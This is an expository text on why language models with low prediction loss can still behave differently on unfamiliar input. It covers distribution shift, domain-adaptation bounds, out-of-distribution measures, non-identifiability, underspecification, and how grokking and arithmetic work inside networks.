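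Accuracy also fell as sentences passed 20 words and as grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language might need. Length causes trouble with real documents too. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a study of matching classical texts with their English translations, a single request to a model recovered over 93% of the matches in chunks of about 850 words, but 71.5% in whole documents. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025), most models' translations deteriorated sharply at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and one model summarised the text instead of translating it. Long documents may be harder in themselves, but at least part of the problem is that the length is unfamiliar. In *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), a study of African languages, models trained on longer documents coped better with long inputs than models trained on single sentences.

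When a rule in a familiar task is changed, the instruction calls for a different answer than the patterns in the corpus suggest. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave five models descriptions of fictional languages whose rules go against common patterns in ordinary text, but no sample outputs. For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it. Some outputs matched a complicated translation key exactly, while other models failed the same task. This is good evidence against the claim that language models can only reproduce surface patterns, though it doesn't show how reliably any of them can depart from those patterns.

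Facts later than the corpus are easier to study, because new words can be dated. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words and tested 21 models on words from before and after each model's training cutoff. Commercial models correctly defined an average of 34.7% of the earlier words and 11.1% of the later ones. The five models examined more closely could define only 13–30% of words from the cutoff year itself, presumably because little text containing those words existed yet, so the cutoff isn't a sharp boundary.

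Kim and colleagues left out old words with new meanings because it is hard to say when a new meaning became established. Such words may be more misleading than new ones, since their spelling gives no sign that the meaning has changed. *NEO-BENCH* (2024) included many familiar words in new senses. GPT-4 and other systems of the time correctly translated only about 34–47% of 100 sentences with new terms.

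The last kind arises because models are trained to continue real text (teacher forcing) but in use must continue from their own output. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of getting every step right fell below 50% within 15 turns.

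To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Errors therefore made later errors more likely, whereas the simple formula for compounding errors assumes a constant error rate per step. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that wrote out their reasoning first were not affected. In the novel, the model predicts chapter 20 from text that includes the wrong name from chapter 3.

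### Changed inputs and changed answers

In the simpler kind of shift, the distribution of inputs $x$ changes but the correct answer $y$ to each input stays the same, so $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ doesn't. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written corpus, but a Kalamang sentence has the same correct translation whether or not the training data contains it. Likewise, the correct answer to a question about a very long document doesn't depend on whether the training data contains documents that long.

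The redefined term changes $p(y \mid x)$ itself, so the correct translation of the same contract is different today from what it was two weeks ago. Better prediction of the corpus makes the problem worse, because a model that has learned the old usage perfectly gives the highest probability to what is now the wrong word.

Which kind of shift occurs can depend on the prompt. If the user pastes in the new definition, the model receives a longer input whose correct translation has always been the same. The input has then changed rather than the answer, and the model may be able to handle that. Something similar happened in the Korean test. When Kim and colleagues added one sentence that used the new word, commercial models correctly defined 31.2% of the words from after their cutoff, up from 11.1%.

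### A bound on error in a new domain

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) worked out what low error in one domain guarantees about another. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a function that gives the correct label for each input. Their theorem concerns classifiers with two possible outputs, such as a program that decides whether to translate the English word "bank" into French as *banque* (a financial bank) or *rive* (a riverside). Suppose its developers trained it on news, the source domain, and want to use it on geography textbooks, the target domain.

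Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of rules that the program could learn, $h$ the rule it did learn, and $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ the error rates in the source and target domains. Leaving aside a margin for sampling error, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda .$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is what training reduces. Say it is 2%.

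The middle term measures the distance between the two input distributions, $D_S$ and $D_T$. Any two rules in $\mathcal{H}$ may disagree more often on news than on geography, or less often. Half the distance is the largest difference between these two disagreement rates over all pairs of rules. We assume here that this difference is 10 percentage points.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that any single rule can have on the two domains. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of the news sentences and 2% of the geography sentences, $\lambda$ is 3%. The program's error on geography is then at most 15%.

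The proof compares $h$ with the best joint rule, $h^*$. On geography, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two rules disagree. They disagree on geography at most 10 percentage points more often than on news. On news, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these limits gives the bound.

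The redefined term shows why $\lambda$ is necessary. Suppose users send the same mix of sentences as before, but the correct label has flipped for the 5% that contain the term. The inputs haven't changed, so the distance is zero. Any single rule gets each of those sentences wrong either before or after the change, so $\lambda$ is at least 5%. A classifier that was perfect before the change is now wrong 5% of the time. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that even a distance of zero may not be enough for good performance in the new domain.

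Ben-David and colleagues chose their distance because researchers can estimate it from unlabelled examples. Researchers train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the more easily it succeeds, the greater the distance. Better-known distances, such as the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any set of inputs, can't be estimated accurately from finite samples without further assumptions.

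But even this distance can't be usefully estimated for a language model. Estimating it requires samples from both domains, and most developers don't release their corpora. An open-ended task, such as translating whatever users send, has no fixed distribution to sample from. The margin for sampling error also grows with the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension were a billion, which seems modest for a network with hundreds of billions of parameters, a trillion samples from each domain would still leave a margin of about 0.95, close to the maximum possible error rate of 1.

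A large network can easily distinguish English news from Kalamang, so half the distance between them would be close to 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing, even for a model that translated Kalamang perfectly. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for success to carry over, but not necessary.

Computing $\lambda$ requires correct answers in the new domain and a search through every rule the network could represent. Anyone who had those answers could measure the model's error directly. It also isn't clear what $\lambda$ would mean for an open-ended task such as translation, where a paragraph has many acceptable versions. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that the bound extends to real-valued losses if they are bounded, but the loss in pretraining has no upper limit.

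The bound is still useful as a list of the assumptions needed to draw an inference from low source error. Source error can fall while target error rises. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* when they fine-tuned a small Qwen model to predict reference translations. The prompts contained dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages. The model's overlap with the reference translations, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.34 to 0.60 on varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, that were in the fine-tuning data. Its average overlap on five unrelated languages fell from 0.18 to 0.09.

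### Why the label is hard to apply

Whether an input is unfamiliar to a model depends on the model's training data, which outsiders can rarely check. Jeong and colleagues tested whether models did better on constructed languages that appeared more often in training. They counted how often eight-token sequences from each language appeared in the training data of OLMo-2, which was, to their knowledge, the latest open-weight model with a searchable corpus. More exposure was associated with better translation for languages with borrowed vocabulary, but not for those with invented vocabulary. Outsiders couldn't do this count for most commercial models. Some vendors don't publish a training cutoff, so Kim and colleagues had to use the release month instead.

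Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, can make memory look like skill on unfamiliar problems. Searching the corpus for exact copies helps, but it misses paraphrases and translations. Petty and colleagues excluded contamination by generating their vocabulary from scratch, and some reasoning benchmarks use similar methods. But only the words were new, because Petty and colleagues designed the grammars to have subjects, verbs and nested clauses like those of natural languages. Whether such a language counts as unfamiliar therefore depends on whether one considers its words or its grammar.

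People often say that neural networks can interpolate but not extrapolate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun examined this claim in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), using a standard definition. A network interpolates when a new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. On a line, this means the new point lies between the smallest and largest training points.

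With many dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. A point in the hull must at least lie within the data's range on every coordinate. With 999 training points and one coordinate, a new point from the same source does so 99.8% of the time. With 1,000 independent coordinates, the chance is about 14%, and the hull is much smaller than the box those ranges define. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, the training set needs roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ points before new ones usually fall inside the hull. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and $6 \times 10^{27}$ for 200.

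They found the same thing with real images. When they used just 30 of the 512 dimensions of a trained network's internal representation, between 0% and 14% of test images fell inside the hull, depending on the dataset. These images were in-distribution because they came from the same source as the training images. Networks classify such images well, so in this sense they routinely extrapolate successfully. Anyone who says language models can't extrapolate must be using the word in a different sense.

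Text raises a further problem because a sentence has no natural coordinates. Changing one letter may only misspell a word, or it may change what the sentence means. Researchers therefore measure distance using the numbers that a network computes from the text. Hardly any input lies inside the convex hull of the training data in that space either, so they have to measure how far an input is from the training data, rather than whether it falls inside the hull.

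The model's own probabilities don't reliably show whether a text is unfamiliar. Ganguly and colleagues point to earlier findings that out-of-distribution inputs can receive high likelihoods. For example, a page that repeats one word a thousand times is very unusual, but it is easy to predict after the first line. Some ordinary text, such as a list of telephone numbers, is also very hard to predict.

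### Measuring distance inside the model

To test an internal measure, researchers need inputs they know are unfamiliar to the model. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. They then gave it text with typos in a growing share of the words. The model read one character at a time, so a misspelling couldn't change how a tokenizer split the word.

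To look inside the network, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's internal activations from a small number of features. Here it converted the 512 numbers that represent each character at a given layer into 4,096 features, most of them zero. Suresh and colleagues reasoned that an unfamiliar input would need more features, or that the autoencoder would rebuild its activations less accurately. They combined the two in what they call an energy score:

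$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \ln \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $x$ is the activations, $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data. The strength of feature $i$ is $z_i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples in which it is active. Rarer features have more weight, from zero for a feature active in half of the examples to 4.6 for one active in 1% of them.

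As the share of misspelled words rose from none to all, the number of active features at the sixth of the network's eight layers increased almost steadily, by nearly 30%. With typos in half the words, the average energy score was 568.7, clearly above the 527.9 for the same stories without typos. But with typos in 20% of the words, many stories scored within the normal range, so the score couldn't reliably identify individual stories with that many typos.

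The autoencoder had also trained only on clean stories, so some of the increase may reflect its unfamiliarity with typos rather than the language model's. The experiment doesn't separate the two. Still, when Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on misspelled stories, it learned to cope with typos better from stories with high energy scores than from those with low scores.

The energy score's correlations with two established measures were both below 0.09 in absolute value. One measure was the entropy of the model's predictions. The other was Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average training representation, adjusted for how much representations vary in each direction. So measures that all supposedly track distance from the training data can rank the same stories in almost unrelated orders.

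Larger models also did worse with typos. When 5% of the words in a set of exam questions were misspelled, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. But misspelled text is hardly outside these models' training distribution, because the web is full of typos. Suresh and colleagues could test a clear case of unfamiliar text only because they controlled the training corpus.

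*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite pattern. On harder questions and longer contexts, a model's activity was concentrated in fewer of its internal dimensions. Both results can be true because Jin and colleagues looked at the raw numbers in the last layer, while Suresh and colleagues counted an autoencoder's features in an earlier one. Jin and colleagues also varied difficulty more than familiarity, for example by adding wrong options to multiple-choice questions. But in a small model trained on artificial facts, they found that activity spread out again as the model mastered its training data, which suggests a link with familiarity. The trend is consistent across whole datasets but noisy for single inputs, so users can't yet rely on it to judge whether a particular prompt is unfamiliar.

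## Why models with the same prediction error can differ on unfamiliar input

Two models can predict ordinary text equally well and still respond to an unfamiliar prompt in completely different ways, even if both have reached the lowest possible loss. The loss is an average over text from the training distribution, so it constrains a model's behaviour tightly on common text, loosely on rare text, and not at all on text that never occurs in that distribution.

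### The lookup table

Consider first the loss on the training set itself. If a context $c$ occurs $N(c)$ times in the corpus, and the token $v$ follows it $N(c,v)$ times, then the total loss on the tokens that follow $c$ is

$$-\sum_v N(c,v)\,\ln q(v \mid c).$$

As in the tea-and-coffee example, this is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the observed frequencies:

$$q(v \mid c) = \frac{N(c,v)}{N(c)}.$$

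The model with the lowest possible training loss is a lookup table of how often each word follows each context in the training data. If "Once upon a" starts 1,000 documents and "time" comes next in 990 of them, the table gives "time" a probability of 990/1,000, or 0.99. For a context that never occurs, both counts are zero and the ratio is 0/0, so any prediction there is compatible with the lowest training loss.

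Unseen contexts are also the norm, because a context includes everything before the token. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) studied the Pythia models, which have a public training corpus and read up to 2,048 tokens at a time. A string of even 20 tokens seldom occurs twice in that corpus, and about 99% of the contexts in a full window are longer than that. The table would have memorised nearly the whole training set but would have no prediction for almost all the tokens in a new document, so a model that predicts held-out text well can't be this table.

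Real models match parts of the table, though. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from the corpus and measured the total variation distance between the table's probabilities and those of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For 20% of the contexts it was at most 0.0056, an almost perfect match. Many of the best matches were boilerplate, such as the "A:" that introduces an answer on question-and-answer pages, which occurs millions of times and nearly always continues in the same way. Agreement generally improved with larger models and longer training. However, Izzo sampled evenly across contexts of different lengths and frequencies, so repeated contexts are heavily over-represented and the 20% doesn't apply to ordinary running text.

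Rare contexts had some of the worst matches. In the worst-matched tenth, the median context occurred twice in the corpus. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once, so the table gives a probability of 1 to the token that came next. The largest model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 470 equally likely tokens. This uncertainty raises its loss on the training set but makes for a better prediction on a new document.

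The models also matched the table poorly on some very common contexts that have many possible continuations. For example, one code fragment that comes just before the name of a new variable occurs 14,151 times. The table's uncertainty there is equivalent to about 310 equally likely tokens, and the largest model's to about 1,000. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the largest model's mismatch with the table rose with the variety of continuations (rank correlation 0.81). With so many observations, the table should be close to the true frequencies, so the model is less accurate than the table in these cases.

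A transformer can't reproduce every possible table, because it computes the scores for its whole vocabulary from at most a few thousand internal numbers. To check whether this limit explained the mismatches, Izzo fitted an approximation constrained only by this limit. It came much closer to the table than the trained models did, at least on the sampled contexts. So the models smooth over the exact counts for some other reason, either how the network works or how training adjusts it. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner settle on one solution rather than another that fits equally well. Since the training loss doesn't constrain predictions on unseen contexts, those predictions must depend on the model's inductive bias.

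### Prompts that never occur

Fresh text from the same source is a stricter test than the training set. Suppose, then, that a model has the lowest possible expected loss on unlimited text from the training distribution $P$. Split each text into a beginning $s$ and a continuation $y$. The model's probability for the whole text is $Q(s)\,Q(y \mid s)$, so its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[-\ln Q(s)\big] + \sum_s P(s)\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid s)}\big[-\ln Q(y \mid s)\big].$$

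The second term multiplies the loss on the continuation of each beginning $s$ by $P(s)$, the probability of that beginning. If $P(s)$ is zero, the product is zero, so replacing all of the model's continuations of $s$ with correct answers, wrong answers or gibberish would not change its expected loss.

Statisticians call this situation non-identifiability, meaning that two different models have the same loss on the available data. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated it with a very small artificial language. Its strings, such as "aabb" and "aaaabbbb", follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's must be equal, and no a may follow a b. They trained a small transformer on every valid string up to a maximum length, so there were no other valid strings within that limit to learn from.

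They then gave the model prompts of eight letters. Only five of the 256 possible prompts can begin a valid string, for example "aaaaabbb". The others, such as "abaaabba", cannot, but the model can still add letters to make the numbers of a's and b's equal. Whether it does so has no effect on the loss, because these prompts have zero probability in the training distribution.

The transformer equalised the counts in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained network never did. Reizinger and colleagues also trained two other groups of models on the ordinary strings plus some that broke the pattern. These extra strings ended with unequal counts for one group and equal counts for the other. The extra training applied only to the completions, so it didn't teach the models to expect the broken prompts.

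| Extra training | Loss on valid strings | Counts equal after broken prompts | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34–63% |
| Completions with unequal counts | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Completions with equal counts | 0.0199 | 83% | 63–100% |

The losses are close but not identical, and the models that always failed had the highest. A sceptic might suspect that these small differences in loss carry some information about the behaviour. A follow-up makes that less plausible. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained several kinds of network on the same language, without any sabotage or help. All the networks in the comparison below completed the ordinary prompts perfectly. The transformer had the highest loss, 0.022, and equalised the counts after broken prompts in 66% of cases. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, and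 Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer, both had a loss of 0.019 but managed only 38% and 30%. (Mészáros and colleagues recorded the best accuracy each network reached during training, which may be why their transformer did better than the earlier one.)

### Prompts that occur very rarely

The training corpus of a large language model is much more varied than strings of a's and b's, and few prompts are impossible in it. If every text has a probability above zero, only one set of predictions has exactly the lowest expected loss. Models approach that minimum but never reach it, and models with a loss only slightly above it can still differ greatly on unfamiliar input.

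Suppose that documents beginning with a chess problem on a hexagonal board have a probability $d$ under $P$. Take a model whose predictions match $P$ perfectly, and change everything it writes after such a beginning. Let $K$ be the average divergence, in nats, between the correct continuations and the changed ones. The divergence is zero for all other documents, so the expected loss per document rises by

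$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = d \times K.$$

If $d$ is one in a billion and $K$ is 10, the average loss increases by 0.00000001 nats. A divergence of 10 nats is drastic enough that if the original model was certain of the correct solution, the altered model gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Yet nobody could detect the change from the average loss, because repeated runs of the same training procedure in the a-and-b experiment differed by about 0.001 nats, 100,000 times as much. A held-out set of a million documents would have only about a 0.1% chance of containing one such problem.

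The same formula also implies that if a model's divergence from $P$ is $\varepsilon$ nats per document, its average divergence after a prompt type of probability $d$ is at most $\varepsilon / d$. As with Cao and Vempala's theorem, this guarantees nothing for rare types. But if a type begins one document in ten and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the average divergence after it is at most 0.1 nats, so low loss does guarantee good predictions there.

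Reizinger and colleagues call a property ε-non-identifiable if a model can be within a divergence of ε from a source that has the property and still lack it. They prove that in-context learning can be ε-non-identifiable. Their proof starts from an earlier theorem about artificial documents, each of which follows one of many hidden patterns. A perfect predictor of these documents can infer the pattern from examples in its prompt, and with enough examples it assigns the highest probability to the right answer.

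To remove this ability, Reizinger and colleagues construct a second model that gives the same probabilities as the first except for the final answer after a prompt with exactly $n$ examples. For that answer, they shift just enough probability between the two most likely options to reverse their order, so the second model's top answer is always wrong. Its divergence from the first model is at most about 0.7 nats times the probability that a document has the form of such a prompt, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. If each additional example at least halved that probability, the divergence for prompts with 30 examples would be below a billionth of a nat.

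So no matter how close to the source we require a model to be, some model that meets the requirement fails at in-context learning on sufficiently long prompts. The altered model can still learn from prompts with a different number of examples, so it has not lost the ability altogether. This failure is also consistent with the theorem of Riechers and colleagues that a model with the lowest possible loss learns in context on average over training documents. Prompts with a long series of examples are too rare in the artificial corpus to affect that average much.

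### Earlier work on underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They contrast this with cases in which the training data conflicts with the intended use. For example, one system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so the most accurate predictor for those images had to use them, and it would then do worse on unmarked skin. An underspecified problem has no such conflict, so a predictor that also works elsewhere may be just as accurate on the training domain, but its held-out accuracy gives no reason to choose it over the others.

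D'Amour and colleagues tested this on BERT, among other systems. They pretrained it five times with different random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and other random choices in training. They then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 resulting classifiers scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Scores varied much more on harder tests, such as sentences with misspellings or misleading overlaps in wording, and the standard score usually predicted them poorly. Its rank correlation with the score on one set of misleading overlaps was 0.07, so choosing a classifier for that set by its standard score would have been little better than choosing at random.

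Networks that give the same probabilities for every text can also differ in usefulness, because their parameters may differ and so they may respond differently to further training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied this with text from artificial sources whose exact entropy they could calculate. They pretrained networks to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal numbers to identify a hidden grammatical category in the sentence.

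A language model can have a lower loss but less useful internal representations. In experiments by Liu and colleagues on text from one artificial grammar, the lowest possible loss was 3.196. An ordinary network reached 3.204, and a classifier built on it was 89.9% accurate. Another network of the same size, which they had trained to be less useful for such tasks, reached 3.206, and its classifier was 83.1% accurate. They also considered an ideal network whose internal numbers were the correct probabilities for each context. Its loss was a perfect 3.196, but its classifier was 71.2% accurate. The test sentences came from the same source as the training text, so unfamiliar input did not cause these gaps.

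### Does ordinary training find such models?

Some of these examples are contrived. Reizinger and colleagues had to deliberately train a transformer to get the counts wrong, and their counterexample for in-context learning is a mathematical construction rather than a trained network. One could accept the mathematics and still argue that ordinary training never produces such models.

Decent evidence supports this objection. All 20 ordinary transformers in the a-and-b experiment equalised the counts in at least 34% of cases, even though a model that never did so could have had practically the same loss. Liu and colleagues found that, among networks with equal loss, standard training tended to produce the more useful ones. Larger models also seem to depend less on chance. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes with nine new random seeds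 each. Izzo used such runs to compare models that differed only in the random elements of training. At the larger sizes, these models were closer to one another than to the lookup table.

But models agree less reliably where the corpus contains fewer examples. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the divergence between models that differed only in their seed. Larger models grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones diverged early and never converged again. Predictions of infrequent tokens converged less reliably than predictions of frequent ones. Neither comparison tested whether the models would also agree on unfamiliar prompts.

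Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested unfamiliar input in *Sometimes I am a Tree* and found that ordinary training produced models with opposite behaviour. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The statement "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes a question if you move "does" to the front. This fits both the correct English rule of moving the main auxiliary verb and a simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", because the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does".

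All the networks scored 100% on new questions of the ambiguous kind. When questions were the only training data, none of the 50 random seeds led to the correct rule on the other kind. In further experiments, the training data also included statements that the network only had to copy. When these all had a clause in the middle, as in the sentence about the singing unicorn, the networks strongly favoured the correct rule, although they had never been trained to turn such a sentence into a question. With some mixtures of copied sentences, the result depended on the seed. Some runs kept switching between rules, and those that stabilised scored either about 100% or about 0% on the other kind of question.

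These networks had a vocabulary of only 72 items, and a real corpus contains many questions that would distinguish the two rules. But the result refutes the claim that ordinary training always finds the same solution. It also suggests how a large model might fail without sabotage, when a simpler rule works on everything relevant in the corpus.

Routine training choices can matter in larger models too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, pretrained two models with 3 billion parameters on the same data. They trained one with a standard optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, and the other with a version modified to favour parameters at which different sources of text produce similar gradients. The pretraining losses were almost the same, at 1.606 and 1.602 respectively, but the first model solved 44% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and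 the second solved 59%.

The 15-point gain on GSM8K is striking for a difference in loss of 0.004 nats, but it was the largest of eight. The average score rose from 37.1% to 40.3%, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell. The modified model's prediction error on GSM8K was only 0.032 nats lower, so the 15-point gain may exaggerate the improvement. In a pair of smaller models with identical losses, the gain on GSM8K was 2 points. The average gains at both sizes still suggest that the choice of optimiser affected something that the pretraining loss didn't measure.

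A model with a lower pretraining loss can even end up worse after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a model with 1 billion parameters that differ only in *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step. The version with the lowest pretraining loss, 2.6088, did noticeably worse after fine-tuning than versions with losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064. These cases are exceptions, and a lower loss still tends to go with better performance. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), seven variants of a small model all had a lower loss and a higher average benchmark score than the original, although the variant with the lowest loss didn't have the highest score.

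The objection is partly right, because training doesn't choose at random among models with the same loss. Even so, low loss can't explain why a model behaves well on unfamiliar input, since badly behaved models can have the same loss. Anyone who expects good behaviour because networks usually turn out that way is relying on an additional premise, based on evidence about architectures, training data and optimisers, though it may be a sensible one.

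The mathematics also doesn't show that a text predictor must fail outside its corpus. The ordinary transformer often kept the counts equal, although doing so didn't lower its loss, and a model that did so 83% of the time had much the same loss. No single architecture's inductive bias is best for every rule. Mészáros and colleagues also tested a language in which a block of b's comes before an even number of a's. When a prompt broke the order, the LSTM still made the number of a's even every time, while the transformer did so in only 7% of cases. The transformer also did badly on ordinary prompts in this language, even though its test loss of 0.039 was close to the LSTM's 0.037.

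## General procedures or special-case rules: what training leaves in the parameters

How a network responds to unfamiliar input depends on how it computes its predictions. It may have learned one procedure that handles every input of a certain kind, or a collection of rules that each cover some cases. Researchers have tried to find out which of these training produces. Some studies examine a network's internal computations, and others work out what model of the world its outputs imply.

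### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

Every learner needs an inductive bias, because data alone don't determine the answers for unseen inputs. If a learner has the correct yes-or-no labels for ten inputs and every possible labelling is equally likely, half the labellings that fit those ten give an eleventh input a yes and half give it a no. Any learner therefore has a 50% chance of labelling the eleventh correctly. The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this result. No learning algorithm does better than another on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over all the functions that could have produced the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use the theorem to define inductive bias as the functions a learner tends to settle on when it extrapolates from limited data.

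Real data don't meet the theorem's condition, because grammar, arithmetic and physics produce some patterns far more often than others. A learner whose bias suits those patterns can do much better than chance, but the theorem still rules out a learner that extrapolates well from all possible data.

A language model's bias has several sources. One is the architecture, since different designs completed broken strings differently in the a-and-b experiment. Another is the optimiser, including settings such as weight decay. The variety of the data also matters. Qin and colleagues' networks tended to follow the correct rule for forming questions when the corpus also contained certain statements. The order of learning matters because whatever a network learns first changes the errors that later training has to correct. Networks also tend to settle on functions that are simple in the sense of being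 easy for that network to find and compute, which may not match a person's idea of simplicity.

### Modular addition: memorising, then a procedure

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number, the modulus, so with a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 = 7. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the table for operations of this kind and tested them on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 8 comes after 7.

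In one run, on division with a modulus of 97, the network got almost all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It did little better than chance on the half of the table it hadn't trained on until about step 100,000, but was almost perfect there by about step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking". Networks trained on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ never generalised in the time allowed, even when they trained on 95% of the table. That table also follows an exact rule, but the networks' bias didn't favour that rule.

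Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers below 113, and it eventually got nearly all the other pairs right. The network represents each number as a set of angles, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. Leaving aside the weight on each term, its score for a candidate answer $c$ is approximately

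$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer every cosine is 1 and the total is 5. A single value of $k$ would leave close competitors: with $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998. Over all five values, the same wrong answer gets only 1.4.

When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five frequencies from the output, performance fell to chance. Deleting all the others improved it slightly. They then applied the same deletion to earlier versions of the network:

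- For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised its examples and made no use of the five frequencies.
- Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its test loss stayed high.
- Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and the test loss dropped suddenly.

So the network contained the procedure well before its test results improved. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an extreme case in a simpler kind of network, trained on so many wrong labels that its test accuracy was 0.40%. But an idealised network built from the angles inside it was 95.8% accurate.

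Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters, helps to explain why the memorised answers disappeared. Memorising needs more parameter weight for each additional example, while the trigonometric procedure needs the same amount however many examples there are. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this account, which implies that a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough dataset. Experiments confirmed this, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues' run of a million steps used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only thing that favours the general solution.

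Architecture can also favour general procedures over memorisation. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes limiting a network's freedom to memorise by restricting the size of its internal vectors or forcing it to combine the two inputs symmetrically. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) used 960 training runs to examine how such choices interact.

The trigonometric procedure is general, but only for a fixed set of inputs and one modulus. It covers all 12,769 pairs, including the 70% that the network never trained on. The network has no input symbol for 113 or any larger number, and the procedure's frequencies are wrong for any other modulus.

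### How language models add

Ordinary language models learn arithmetic from the sums in their training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four such models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. To find which components matter, they ran each model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different sum, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. In the smaller Llama 3 model, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to produce the right answers for any one operation.

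Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number lies in a certain interval. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules like these. Each rule slightly raises the right answer's score, along with the scores of many wrong answers, but the right answer is raised by the most rules and so usually gets the highest score. The researchers call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

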